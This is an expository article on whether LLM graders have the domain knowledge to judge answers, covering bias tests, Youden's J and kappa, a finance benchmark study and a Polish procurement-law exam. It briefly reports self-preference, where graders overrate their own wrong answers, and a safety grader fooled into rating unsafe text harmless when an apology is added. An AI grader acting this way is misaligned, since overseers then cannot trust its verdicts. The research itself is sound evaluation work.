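# Whether a model grader knows the right answer: judge competence in specialised and safety-critical domains

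## What a model grader does, and how competence differs from bias

A model grader is a large language model (LLM) prompted to assess the output of another model, the candidate. Much of the literature calls this LLM-as-a-judge. Developers use graders because human raters are slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics, which count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, fail on questions with many acceptable answers. Graders now compare models on benchmarks, provide feedback for training new models, label datasets and screen live conversations for unsafe content.

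Suppose a grader compares two fluent, well-organised answers about the deadline for an appeal in procurement law, which differ only in the number of days. A grader is biased if it favours an answer for coming first or being longer. But even an unbiased grader needs to know the deadline to judge which answer is right, and whether it does is a matter of competence. Researchers have tested competence much less than bias. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) uses measurement theory to make the same criticism, that the field has mostly checked whether graders are consistent and rarely whether they measure the right thing.

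### What goes in and what comes out

In single scoring, the grader receives an instruction, a question and one answer, and returns a number. The standard prompt, from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), asks the grader to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, then give a rating from 1 to 10. Accuracy is one of six criteria, and the prompt doesn't specify how to weight them, so the weighting depends on the model.

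In pairwise comparison, the grader sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. This is often easier than giving an answer an absolute score. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Justice or Prejudice?* that a grader scoring a single answer, with nothing to compare it to, is easily swayed by its context. But comparison also has drawbacks. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, and a win shows only that one answer beat another, so an answer can win even when both are wrong.

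In a pass-or-fail check, the grader gives a verdict on one output, often with a reason. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, for example, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) had graders check whether an answer cited a document that was still in force. The grader replied with "PASS" or "FLAG" and a list of findings, naming a document and choosing one reason from a closed list for each. Asking for the reason matters because a grader can reject a wrong answer for a fault the answer does not have.

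Any of these formats can include a reference answer, which the grader is to treat as correct. The grader then only has to recognise whether the candidate's answer matches the reference, without knowing the answer itself. Zheng and colleagues tried this on ten maths questions, showing GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders, for twenty judgements. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of the 20. When the prompt told it to solve the problem first, the failures fell to 6, and with a reference answer they fell to 3.

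The reference in that experiment was GPT-4's own solution, written before it saw the candidates' answers. So GPT-4 could often solve the maths problems itself, but the wrong answers it was grading had misled it. This remedy works only if the grader can solve the problem. If it can't, someone who can has to write the reference.

### What the MT-Bench result showed

The case for model graders rests historically on the same 2023 paper. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, with ten in each of eight categories such as writing, roleplay, coding, maths and general knowledge. Six models answered the questions, then GPT-4 and 58 people voted on which of two answers was better. The people cast about 3,000 votes. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. People quote this result as "over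 80% agreement with humans". With ties counted, the first-turn figures were 66% and 63%. Random voting would give 50% without ties and 33% with them.

The agreement between GPT-4 and the human voters is a fair result about general chat, but it does not show competence in a specialty. The questions were general, and one of the knowledge questions asks how GDP, inflation and unemployment relate, then asks for the same explanation as if to a five-year-old. The voters were mostly graduate students. Zheng and colleagues count them as experts because they were more skilled than the average crowd worker, but that is a much lower standard than being a practitioner judging work in her own field. The voters also chose the answer they preferred, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this combined accuracy, relevance and creativity in a single measure. The agreement figure therefore does not show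 how often GPT-4 and the voters agreed on what was true.

Some of the comparisons were also easy. Agreement rose from about 70% when the models being compared were closely matched to nearly 100% when they were very unequal. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that predictors using only the surface form of the two answers reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. GPT-4 did better than that, but a fair part of its agreement with humans could be achieved without understanding the answers.

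When voters in the 2023 study disagreed with GPT-4, they were then shown its explanation. They found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4 may have noticed something they had missed. But a fluent explanation can also persuade readers who have no independent way to check it, and most readers have no such way on a specialist question.

### Bias: the verdict moves when it should stay put

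The usual test for bias changes something irrelevant to an answer's correctness and checks whether the verdict changes. Ye and colleagues compare the grader's output on the original prompt, y, with its output on the altered one, ŷ. If the two differ, the grader is biased with respect to whatever changed. They list twelve kinds of bias. Swapping the order of two answers tests for position bias, padding an answer tests for a preference for length, and attaching a well-known model's name tests whether stated authorship affects the verdict. They also test the effect of adding an invented citation.

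Early graders did badly on tests of position and length bias. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%. They also took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list to each, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the longer version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9%.

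Later models are less susceptible to bias. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often adding an irrelevant feature turns a correct verdict wrong, across twelve types of bias. The rate was 35% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 10% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

In the same paper, Zhou and colleagues distinguish bias from incompetence. A verdict ought to depend only on the quality of the answer for the task, which they call Q. A grader is biased when its verdict shifts with tone, layout or context while Q stays fixed. It makes a *judgment error* when it fails to estimate Q because it lacks the knowledge or the reasoning. Their example is a question about the square root of 36. One answer gives 6, and the other gives 7 on the grounds that 7 times 7 is 36. A grader that prefers the 7 has made a judgment error because it failed to check the arithmetic.

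Ye and colleagues had classified failures of this sort as a bias, which they called "fallacy oversight". Zhou and colleagues object that this confuses what a model cannot do with what it tends to favour. They seem to be right, if only because the remedies differ. Shuffling the order of the answers removes much of the position bias but doesn't help a grader that lacks legal knowledge.

### Competence: the verdict stays put when it should move

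The opposite test measures competence. An evaluator makes a right answer wrong, or a wrong answer right, and checks whether the grader's verdict changes to match. Some recent perturbation suites, such as *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), include edits of this kind alongside edits that leave correctness unchanged.

Chen and colleagues formalise the two tests with two probabilities. S is the probability that a verdict stays the same after an edit that leaves the correct verdict unchanged, and R is the probability that it changes after an edit that changes the correct verdict. A good grader has both close to 1. Chen and colleagues prove by a simple construction that neither S nor R limits the other. For any two probabilities s and r, they build a grader that keeps its verdict with probability s after a harmless edit and reverses it with probability r after an edit that matters. Every combination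 is possible because no edit belongs to both groups.

A grader that gives every answer 7 out of 10 has S = 1 and R = 0. Its score is unaffected by length, tone, authorship and forged citations, but also by the content of the answer. A grader that changes its score after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1, so a high R can't be interpreted without also measuring S.

Real graders lean towards the first extreme. Chen and colleagues tested seven of them in four domains on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. Each grader returned a graded score, and the researchers set the cut-off so that they could compare every grader at an S of at least 0.90. At that setting S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, which means the graders missed about two thirds of the edits that should have changed their verdict. They were better, by 0.121,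 at noticing that a claim now covered more situations than that it now sounded more certain. These results show that the gap described in the proof also occurs in practice. The numbers do not carry over to facts about drug doses or pump seals, because overclaiming is a narrow target and much of the evidence for it lies in the wording.

Competence and bias can be logically independent and still be correlated in the models people build. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight graders on LLMBar, a public set of answer pairs in which one answer follows the instruction better. The more accurate graders also changed their verdict less often when the order of the answers changed, with a correlation of −0.957. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, flipped 32% of its verdicts, while the MiniMax models flipped between 12% and 15%. The correlation is striking, but it comes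 from eight models and one dataset of general instructions.

Zhou and colleagues found a weaker link between accuracy and resistance to bias. Two reward models (graders that output only a score, mostly for use in training) were both 83% accurate on unaltered answers, but injected features overturned 23% of one model's correct verdicts and 11% of the other's. A low bias score is probably some evidence that a grader is generally capable, but it is poor evidence that the grader knows a given specialty, because a strong general model can judge consistently across subjects and still lack knowledge in some of them.

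### True-positive rate, true-negative rate, J and kappa

When a set of outputs has known correct verdicts, competence comes down to two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that the grader accepts. The true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect outputs that it rejects. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, a paper from Meta, recommend combining them in a statistic that W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for diagnostic tests:

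J = TPR + TNR − 1

J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, including one that accepts everything. J can also fall below 0, and reversing the grader's verdicts would then give better results.

Many studies report Cohen's kappa instead. It measures agreement between two raters, here the grader and the expert, after subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the chance agreement:

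kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose a grader judges 100 answers, 50 of them correct, and is right on 60% of the correct answers and 60% of the incorrect ones. It accepts 30 correct answers and 20 incorrect ones, so it reports a pass rate of 50%, which is the true rate. Flipping a coin would give the same pass rate on average. But 40% of the answers the grader passed are wrong, and its Youden's J is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. The grader is right 60% of the time where chance would give 50%, so its kappa is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), also 0.2.

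This grader is unbiased in the statistical sense, because its mistakes in opposite directions cancel out and leave the average correct. It might also pass every test for bias related to the order, length or authorship of answers. But it is still close to useless for deciding whether to trust any particular answer.

The cancellation was luck, too. Give the same grader a batch in which 90 answers are correct:

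| | 50 of 100 correct | 90 of 100 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 30 | 54 |
| Incorrect answers accepted | 20 | 4 |
| True pass rate | 50% | 90% |
| Reported pass rate | 50% | 58% |
| J | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.2 | 0.08 |

The same grader now reports a pass rate that is 32 points too low. In the general formula given by Collot and colleagues, a grader reports a pass rate of TPR · x + (1 − TNR) · (1 − x), where x is the true pass rate. A true difference between two candidates is therefore multiplied by J. If one candidate is right 50% of the time and another 80%, this grader reports 50% and 56%, so a 30-point gap becomes a 6-point gap. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found, using real graders on law questions, that a low J alone can severely distort the accuracy a grader reports for a model.

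The table also shows a weakness of kappa, which fell by more than half because the mix of answers changed. Collot and colleagues argue against using kappa to choose graders, because it measures agreement between raters rather than accuracy against the truth. Their argument is persuasive where the truth is settled. In medicine or law, however, the "truth" is usually an expert's label, which another expert may dispute, so kappa is natural to report. But it is not safe to compare kappas from datasets with different shares of correct answers.

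Simple accuracy is a worse measure. In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, 8.3% of 1,000 outputs broke a safety rule, so a grader that never flagged anything would be almost 92% accurate. A grader that caught 57% of the violations also had higher accuracy than one that caught 76%, because the second raised more false alarms on the harmless outputs.

Reporting one rate without the other can mislead just as badly. In a pilot for their test of outdated citations, Shah and colleagues gave graders the texts of both the old and the new document. Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, caught 42 of 48 answers that cited a replaced document, which looks like 88% competence. But it also objected to the same citations when asked about an earlier date, when the old document was still in force and citing it was correct. It rejected about 43 of the 48 in that case, judging from the reported difference, so its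 discrimination was roughly zero. Qwen was objecting to old documents without comparing dates. Given the same texts on half of the items, GPT-5.5 scored 96 points out of 100 on this measure and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71, so Qwen's failure was due to the grader rather than the task.

### Why some fields are thin in training text

A language model gets most of its knowledge from text that its developers could collect, and some fields make little text available. Hospitals cannot publish patient records, and a refinery has several reasons to keep its maintenance logs private. Practitioners also never write down some of what they know. A technician may recognise a failing bearing by its sound, and a lawyer may know which argument a particular tribunal dislikes. Small jurisdictions produce few judgments and fewer commentaries, and if few people use the language, there is little related text to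 make up for the shortage. These points are inferred from public information, because nobody outside the large developers can count what went into their models.

Examples of a field's style are much easier to find than records of the right answer in a particular kind of case. Textbooks, guidelines, brochures and published judgments all display the style, so a model can see many examples of how a clinical note sounds for each one that records what was wrong with a particular kind of patient. There is some evidence that models learn style and knowledge at different rates. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a base model with no training in conversation, on about 3,000 selected dialogues. Its GPT-4 grade on MT-Bench more than doubled, from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Part of the higher grade was deserved,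 since a base model hardly answers questions at all.

The style of a response can mislead graders in the same way. Chehbouni and colleagues describe work by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which adding an apology to unsafe text could lead a safety grader to judge it harmless.

How often a fact appears in training text affects whether a model can answer questions about it. Kandpal and colleagues reported in 2023 that the frequency of an entity (a person, place or thing) predicts accuracy on factual questions. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) separated how often an entity appears from how often a particular name for it appears. In Pythia-12B, an open model whose training text is public, accuracy rose with both frequencies, but more strongly with the entity's than with the name's.

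*NanoKnow* (2026) counted how many of the training documents for nanochat, a small open model, contained the answer to each question. The model was more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in more than fifty documents as when it appeared in one to five. Accuracy also tended to rise with frequency when the model was given a relevant passage to read, so supplying the passage did not fully make up for the answer being rare in the training data.

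These results come from small models, because researchers can count how often a fact appears only when the training text is open. A frontier model of 2026 surely retains more rare facts than Pythia does. The counts are also rough, because *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) treats a fact as present whenever its two entities share a sentence, whatever the sentence says about them. Questions about rare facts may also be harder for reasons other than rarity.

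More important, all of these studies measured how well models answer questions, not how well they grade answers. The claim that graders should do worse in fields with little public text is therefore an inference from two premises: a grader without a reference must know or work out the answer, and models know rare facts less well. The inference is plausible, and Chehbouni and colleagues support the first premise by arguing that weakness at a task may undermine a model as a judge of that task. They also report the opposing view that comparing answers is easier than producing them, in which case a grader might spot a wrong dose without being able to supply the right one. One could also infer from the *NanoKnow* result, though less securely, that a reference answer might help less on obscure matters than on familiar ones.

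## Finance questions: grading answers the grader could not have given

If a grader without a reference answer must know or work out the answer, it should grade badly on questions it cannot answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025; revised April 2026) tested this in business and finance by checking which questions models answered correctly, then having them grade other models' answers to the same questions. Without a reference, the graders agreed well with experts only on questions the graders could answer themselves. A correct reference closed most of the gap in agreement.

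### The questions and the verdicts

Nine analysts wrote 80 two-turn conversations, or 160 questions, with a full reference answer to each. The analysts worked full-time at a financial services company and had at least a bachelor's degree in business or finance. Krumdick and colleagues call the set BFF-Bench, for Business and Finance Fundamentals. Each question and its answer took about an hour to write, clean up and verify.

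One conversation is about IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases. Abigail leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 on 31 March 2024 and another $9,000 on 31 March 2025. The question is what this does to her accounts for the year ending 31 December 2023. Telephones count as low-value assets, so the standard permits a simple treatment that spreads the total cost evenly over the lease. The total is $21,000, or $10,500 a year, and nine months of the lease fall in 2023:

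expense = $10,500 × 9/12 = $7,875

accrued expense = $7,875 − $3,000 = $4,875

Now suppose a candidate answers that the expense for 2023 is $3,000, because that is all Abigail paid that year, and that she owes nothing more until March 2024. This answer is wrong, although its dates and amounts are right and its reasoning sounds sensible. A business records telephone costs in the period when it uses the telephones, regardless of when it pays. A grader has to apply that rule to reject the answer, unless the prompt includes the reference, in which case it only has to compare $3,000 with $7,875.

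Krumdick and colleagues added the 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, with corrected references. Six models then answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 responses. The models ranged from Gemma 2 2B, a very small Google model, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each response received three annotations, each of them "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". For the finance questions, the annotators were the same analysts, who could use any source except a chatbot. They marked a whole response wrong if any part of it was wrong. The set of verdicts is called VERDICTS.

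Five of the six models also served as graders; the sixth, Gemma 2 2B, could not reliably produce a verdict in the required format. In single grading, the grader judged one response correct or incorrect. In pairwise grading, it chose between a correct and an incorrect response shown in both orders, and the result was counted as a tie if its choice changed with the order. Each verdict was a majority vote over five runs.

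The grader worked with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, or with the expert's answer as the reference. Annotators had already marked the graders' own answers, so Krumdick and colleagues knew which questions each grader could answer correctly. GPT-4o got 68.1% of the finance questions right, and no other model got much more than half.

### Agreement with and without the answer

The table gives Cohen's kappa between grader and experts for three of the five graders.

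| Grader | Its own answer was | Pairwise: no reference | Pairwise: own answer | Pairwise: expert's | Single: no reference | Single: own answer | Single: expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
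| Phi-4 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | Incorrect | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

In pairwise grading without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on questions it could not. With the expert's reference, these rose to 0.92 and 0.83. On questions that Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, could not answer, its kappa was −0.08 without the reference, slightly worse than chance, and 0.75 with it.

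Using its own answer as the reference helped GPT-4o when that answer was right (from 0.78 to 0.86) and seems to have hurt when it was wrong (from 0.30 to 0.16). This makes sense because the prompt states that the reference is always correct, so a grader whose own reference is wrong will mark down answers that disagree with it.

The pairwise figures overstate how well the graders would do in practice. Every pair contains one right and one wrong response, often from models of very different quality, and a real user has no such guarantee. Grading responses one at a time is closer to real use. On that task, GPT-4o without a reference reached only 0.46 even on questions it could answer. On questions it could not answer, it reached 0.16 (±0.14), barely better than chance.

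With the expert's reference, GPT-4o's single-grading kappa was unexpectedly higher on questions it could not answer (0.81) than on those it could (0.59). This is probably because kappa, as described earlier, varies with the mix of right and wrong responses. Krumdick and colleagues also report F1, another accuracy measure, and on that the two sets of questions are about equal (0.84 and 0.86). It is safer to compare figures along a row, where the questions and responses stay the same, than down a column.

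Along the row for questions GPT-4o gets wrong, agreement rises from 0.30 to 0.83 when GPT-4o has the expert's reference. The reference adds the correct answer and leaves the question and responses unchanged, so GPT-4o was mostly missing the answer. If these questions were simply harder to grade, because the calculations were longer or the responses messier, agreement would have stayed low. The remaining difference between 0.83 and 0.92 may reflect real difficulty in grading.

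This argument has a weakness, though, because the expert annotators had the same reference as the grader and their guidelines told them to grade as if it were correct. They would therefore agree with the grader even where the reference was debatable. In the lease question, for example, IFRS 16 permits the simple treatment but doesn't require it, so an answer that put the lease on the balance sheet might be defensible. An annotator following the guidelines would still mark it wrong, and so would a grader with the reference. I expect this effect to be small next to the rise from 0.30 to 0.83, because the analysts tried to write questions with one unambiguous answer.

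The test is also less ambiguous than real work. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no consensus or settled on "not sure". This is reasonable in a study of correctness, but it removes cases where professionals disagree and a grader may well struggle too. The specialist questions cover only finance, which at least has written accounting standards.

The graders date from 2024. A frontier model of 2026 would probably answer many more of these questions correctly, so the study's poor results would apply to fewer of them. The study cannot show how well such a model would grade answers to the questions it still got wrong.

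### Wrong references, and what a right one costs

By default, MT-Bench gives graders reference answers written by GPT-4 for its maths and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40 and found that 15 were either wrong or reached a correct final answer through invalid reasoning. For a question about the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), GPT-4 made a sign error, got 0 instead of 3, and wrote that the three points lie on a line.

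To see how much harm this does, people edited the expert references so that they kept their style but reached a wrong final answer. Across the five graders, on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the results were:

| Reference given to the grader | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|
| Expert's answer | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, which people had confirmed as correct | 0.61 |
| An answer to some other question | 0.50 |
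| None | 0.46 |
| Expert's answer, edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

An irrelevant reference did no harm overall, but a plausible wrong one was much worse than none. It led graders to reject correct responses, but rarely to accept incorrect ones. Graders were instructed to judge by the reference, so one that did this perfectly would have rejected nearly every correct response. Part of the remaining agreement therefore came from graders failing to follow the instruction, usually by mistake, such as wrongly stating that the response matched the reference. Only GPT-4o, of the five graders, sometimes identified the reference as wrong and overruled it. In one case, the edited reference had swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account, and GPT-4o still passed the correct response.

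The second row of the table suggests a cheaper way to get references, which is to have a model write them and an expert check them. The kappa of 0.61 is a little lower than 0.69, but the margins of error overlap, so whether a reference is correct seems to matter more than whether an expert wrote it. Krumdick and colleagues recommend that practitioners at least verify their references.

The saving is limited because an expert would still have to write or repair the references for the roughly 51 of 160 finance questions that GPT-4o got wrong. These are also the questions on which GPT-4o most needs a reference when grading.

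If each takes an hour, writing references for the 160 finance questions would take one analyst about four weeks. But a reference can be used to grade every model that takes the test, whereas an expert's verdict covers a single response. Writing references is therefore worthwhile for a fixed benchmark but not for monitoring live conversations, where each question is new. References also allow a cheaper grader. In single grading, Qwen 2.5 7B with expert references reached a kappa of 0.63, while the much stronger GPT-4o without them reached 0.47. Experts can instead write rubrics, which are lists of criteria, and a later section covers their use in finance.

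A correct reference also reduces self-preference, a model's tendency to overrate its own output. In *No Free Labels*, graders accepted their own incorrect responses more often than other models' incorrect responses with every type of reference. The difference was largest when the grader had no reference or used its own answer as the reference, and it shrank when the grader had the expert's answer.

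*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for 37 open models. The more closely a candidate's solutions resembled the grader's own, the more often the grader accepted wrong ones.

So some apparent self-preference probably comes from the grader not knowing the right answer. A model that makes a mistake when answering is likely to make it again when grading, and so to accept its own wrong answer. Krumdick and colleagues also warn that using a grader's own answers as references might increase self-preference, even if someone has verified those answers. Taking the references from a different model seems a sensible precaution.

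### Does answering ability predict grading ability elsewhere?

When whole models are compared, those that answer better mostly grade better too. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that this usually held among eleven graders on 21 tasks, including general knowledge, maths and writing. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a strong correlation between answering and grading ability across 15 models on maths, knowledge and reasoning problems.

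In *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the maths scores of the grader and the two candidates together explained between 85% and 93% of the variation in grading accuracy. Because that figure includes the candidates' scores, it doesn't isolate the effect of the grader's own ability. The best graders recognised a pair of correct answers over 95% of the time, so they looked more accurate when the candidates were strong.

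A correlation across models might only mean that some models are better at everything. Testing whether knowing the answer to a question helps a model grade responses to it requires data on individual questions. For each question, Lin and colleagues recorded whether the grader could answer it, whether the grader judged the candidate's answer correctly, and whether the candidate was right.

The last of these matters because graders are lenient. Mistral Large 2, for instance, marked answers correct 22 percentage points more often than they were. A lenient grader looks accurate whenever the candidate is right, and candidates tend to be right on the same easy questions the grader can answer. Lin and colleagues therefore used a partial correlation, which controls for whether the candidate was right. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of grader and dataset, and never above 0.5.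 They concluded that a model's ability to judge is largely independent of its ability to answer.

I think this conclusion is too strong, and their own breakdown shows why. These are their results for Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of college-level knowledge, with J worked out from the two rates:

| | Grader could answer | Grader could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 96% | 74% |
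| Incorrect answers rejected | 60% | 31% |
| J | 0.56 | 0.05 |

When this grader did not know the answer, it could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. The same calculation for all eleven graders gives a J between 0.36 and 0.70 on questions they could answer, and between 0.05 and 0.16 on the others. The partial correlation for Llama 3.1 405B on this test was only 0.28, but a correlation between two yes-or-no variables can look weak even when the underlying rates differ by 20 or 30 points, which is a large difference in grading.

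This breakdown alone cannot rule out that the unanswered questions were harder to grade, because the graders had no correct references. But it agrees with the finance result and covers 14 subjects instead of one. Lin and colleagues also had graders use their own answers as references. On MMLU-Pro, this improved grading only for models that answered more than half the questions correctly, though the researchers expect the threshold to differ on other datasets. Using GPT-4o's own answers as references had the same mixed effect in finance.

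Zhou, Xu and colleagues sorted problems by how often their 15 models solved them. On problems of medium difficulty, answering ability and grading accuracy had a correlation above 0.9, but on hard problems, stronger models were barely better graders. In maths, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates levelled off at about 0.65, which is a J of 0.3, and in the other subjects it hardly rose.

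The graders' written reasoning suggests one cause. They tend to solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the candidate's. On hard problems, 39.1% of the rejections of correct answers involved a mistake in the grader's own solution. Using a stronger general model as the grader should therefore help with moderately difficult questions. It may do little for questions that nearly every model gets wrong, and specialist work surely includes some of those.

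Grading also gets harder as candidates improve. In the same study, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a newer and stronger model. Weak models contradict themselves, while strong ones make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. In pairs with exactly one correct answer, Stephan and colleagues found that graders often picked it less than 20% of the time when it came from the weaker candidate. A team therefore can't assume that a grader validated on last year's candidates will be as accurate on this year's.

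### When checking is easier than answering

A serious argument against all this is the view, mentioned earlier, that judging an answer can be easier than producing one. Finding the factors of a number, for example, may take far more work than multiplying them to check that they are right.

Some evidence from maths supports the argument. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to very difficult open-ended problems and then checked their own steps. The share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly. But this is a low bar, because a grader that approved every step would match the share written correctly. A higher score means only that the grader rejected more wrong steps than correct ones.

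Lu and colleagues used a more demanding measure, which they call verifier gain. Suppose a system keeps sampling answers from a candidate until the grader accepts one. In the long run, the gain is

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

If a candidate is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers the grader accepts are right, the gain is 15 points. A grader that accepts everything has a gain of zero.

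Across nine benchmarks, gains were larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school maths than for general knowledge and specialist science. Lu and colleagues explain that checking a factual answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. A completed Sudoku contains everything needed to check it, whereas checking a statement of an accounting rule requires outside knowledge.

In the lease question, a grader can check from the page that $10,500 × 9/12 is $7,875, but it needs accounting knowledge to check that telephones count as low-value assets and that a company spreads the cost over the lease. Expert answers in many fields probably also combine reasoning that any careful reader could follow with a few facts on which the whole answer depends. A grader that verifies the reasoning but misses the facts would still write a convincing explanation of its verdict.

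For facts alone, the evidence is mixed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) used invented facts to control how much a model had seen of them. It found that models were better at checking facts than at producing them, but only within a specific range of exposure to the data. It also cites earlier work that found no such advantage for Qwen-2 on Natural Questions, a set of general factual questions. A grader may therefore recognise some answers it could not have given, but relying on this requires knowing how much the grader had seen of the subject.

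None of these studies repeats the finance experiment with a 2026 frontier grader. The nearest recent evidence, about reference answers, comes from *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), which used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to grade answers to general factual questions. The lists of reference answers were often incomplete or out of date. A grader given only those lists rejected about 20% of the factually correct answers and accepted under 3% of the incorrect ones.

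Feng and colleagues then built a grader that accepts an answer if it matches the reference and otherwise uses passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The error on correct answers fell to 8%, and the error on incorrect answers rose to 7%. So newer graders still depend on the quality of their references, but can make up for some gaps if the missing facts are public. This retrieval would not help with a bank's internal policies. A grader can also fail when it has the correct analysis, as one did on a Polish procurement-law exam.

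## A Polish procurement-law exam: marks from a model and from the examiners

Poland's National Appeal Chamber (Krajowa Izba Odwoławcza) hears disputes over public contracts, such as appeals by companies whose bids were rejected. Its members are qualified lawyers who have at least five years' experience in the field and have passed an exam. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had three models take the 2025 exam. The official examiners and GPT-4o each marked the judgments the models wrote. GPT-4o had the correct legal analysis in its prompt, but its marks were 51 to 77 points higher than the examiners', out of 100.

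### The case and the grader

The first part of the exam is a multiple-choice test. In the second, candidates have two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts. To pass, the judgment must score at least 50 points and contain no "cardinal" (fundamental) error. The researchers took the exam after the real candidates had finished, without having seen the case, and handed in each model's first output uncorrected.

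The candidates were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a small open model trained mostly on Polish text. All three could search past rulings and a commentary on the statute.

In the case, a buyer had rejected a bid because one of its supporting documents was incomplete. According to the official analysis, the appeal succeeds because Article 107(2) of the Public Procurement Law required the buyer to ask for the missing material first. Article 107(3) forbids such additions in some situations, but not in this one.

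GPT-4o was instructed to mark like a senior judge reviewing an examinee's work. Its prompt contained eight criteria taken from the examiners' documents, the maximum points for each, and a key of twelve correct findings with the relevant articles. It returned a mark and a list of faults for each criterion.

### Two sets of marks

The table adds together the four small criteria for language.

| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1: examiners | GPT-4.1: GPT-4o | Claude: examiners | Claude: GPT-4o | Bielik: examiners | Bielik: GPT-4o |
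|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 | 15 | 10 | 18 | 1 | 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 | 27 | 8 | 27 | 4 | 25 |
| Logic and wording of the ruling (10) | 7 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Language (10) | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 | 88 | 30 | 90 | 8 | 85 |

The examiners failed all three texts, and would have failed them for fundamental errors even if they had scored enough points to pass. They found that GPT-4.1 had cited irrelevant rulings and addressed an issue that was not in the case. Claude had misapplied several provisions and cited others that do not exist. Bielik had dated its judgment before the appeal and had not interpreted the law at all.

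GPT-4o missed nearly all of this. It described Claude's provisions as "correctly referenced", and in its comments on the three texts it never mentioned an invented article, a missing signature or an impossible date. The examiners found Bielik's text too terse to understand, while GPT-4o called parts of it verbose.

GPT-4o's marks came close to the examiners' only on language, and only for GPT-4.1 and Claude, whose prose was competent. The examiners said that these judgments looked authentic at first glance and that they found the faults on closer reading, whereas GPT-4o seems to have marked on first impression.

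### Leniency or incompetence

A grader that gives higher marks than the experts may just be lenient. If it adds the same number of points to every text, its ranking and the gaps between texts match the experts', and subtracting that number corrects the marks. Subtraction can't correct the marks of a grader that cannot tell good work from bad. Comparing a grader's ranking and gaps with the experts' helps distinguish the two cases.

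GPT-4o's marks were higher than the examiners' by 51 points for GPT-4.1, 60 for Claude and 77 for Bielik, so the text the examiners marked lowest gained the most. The examiners put GPT-4.1 seven points ahead of Claude and 29 ahead of Bielik, while GPT-4o put it two points behind Claude and three ahead of Bielik.

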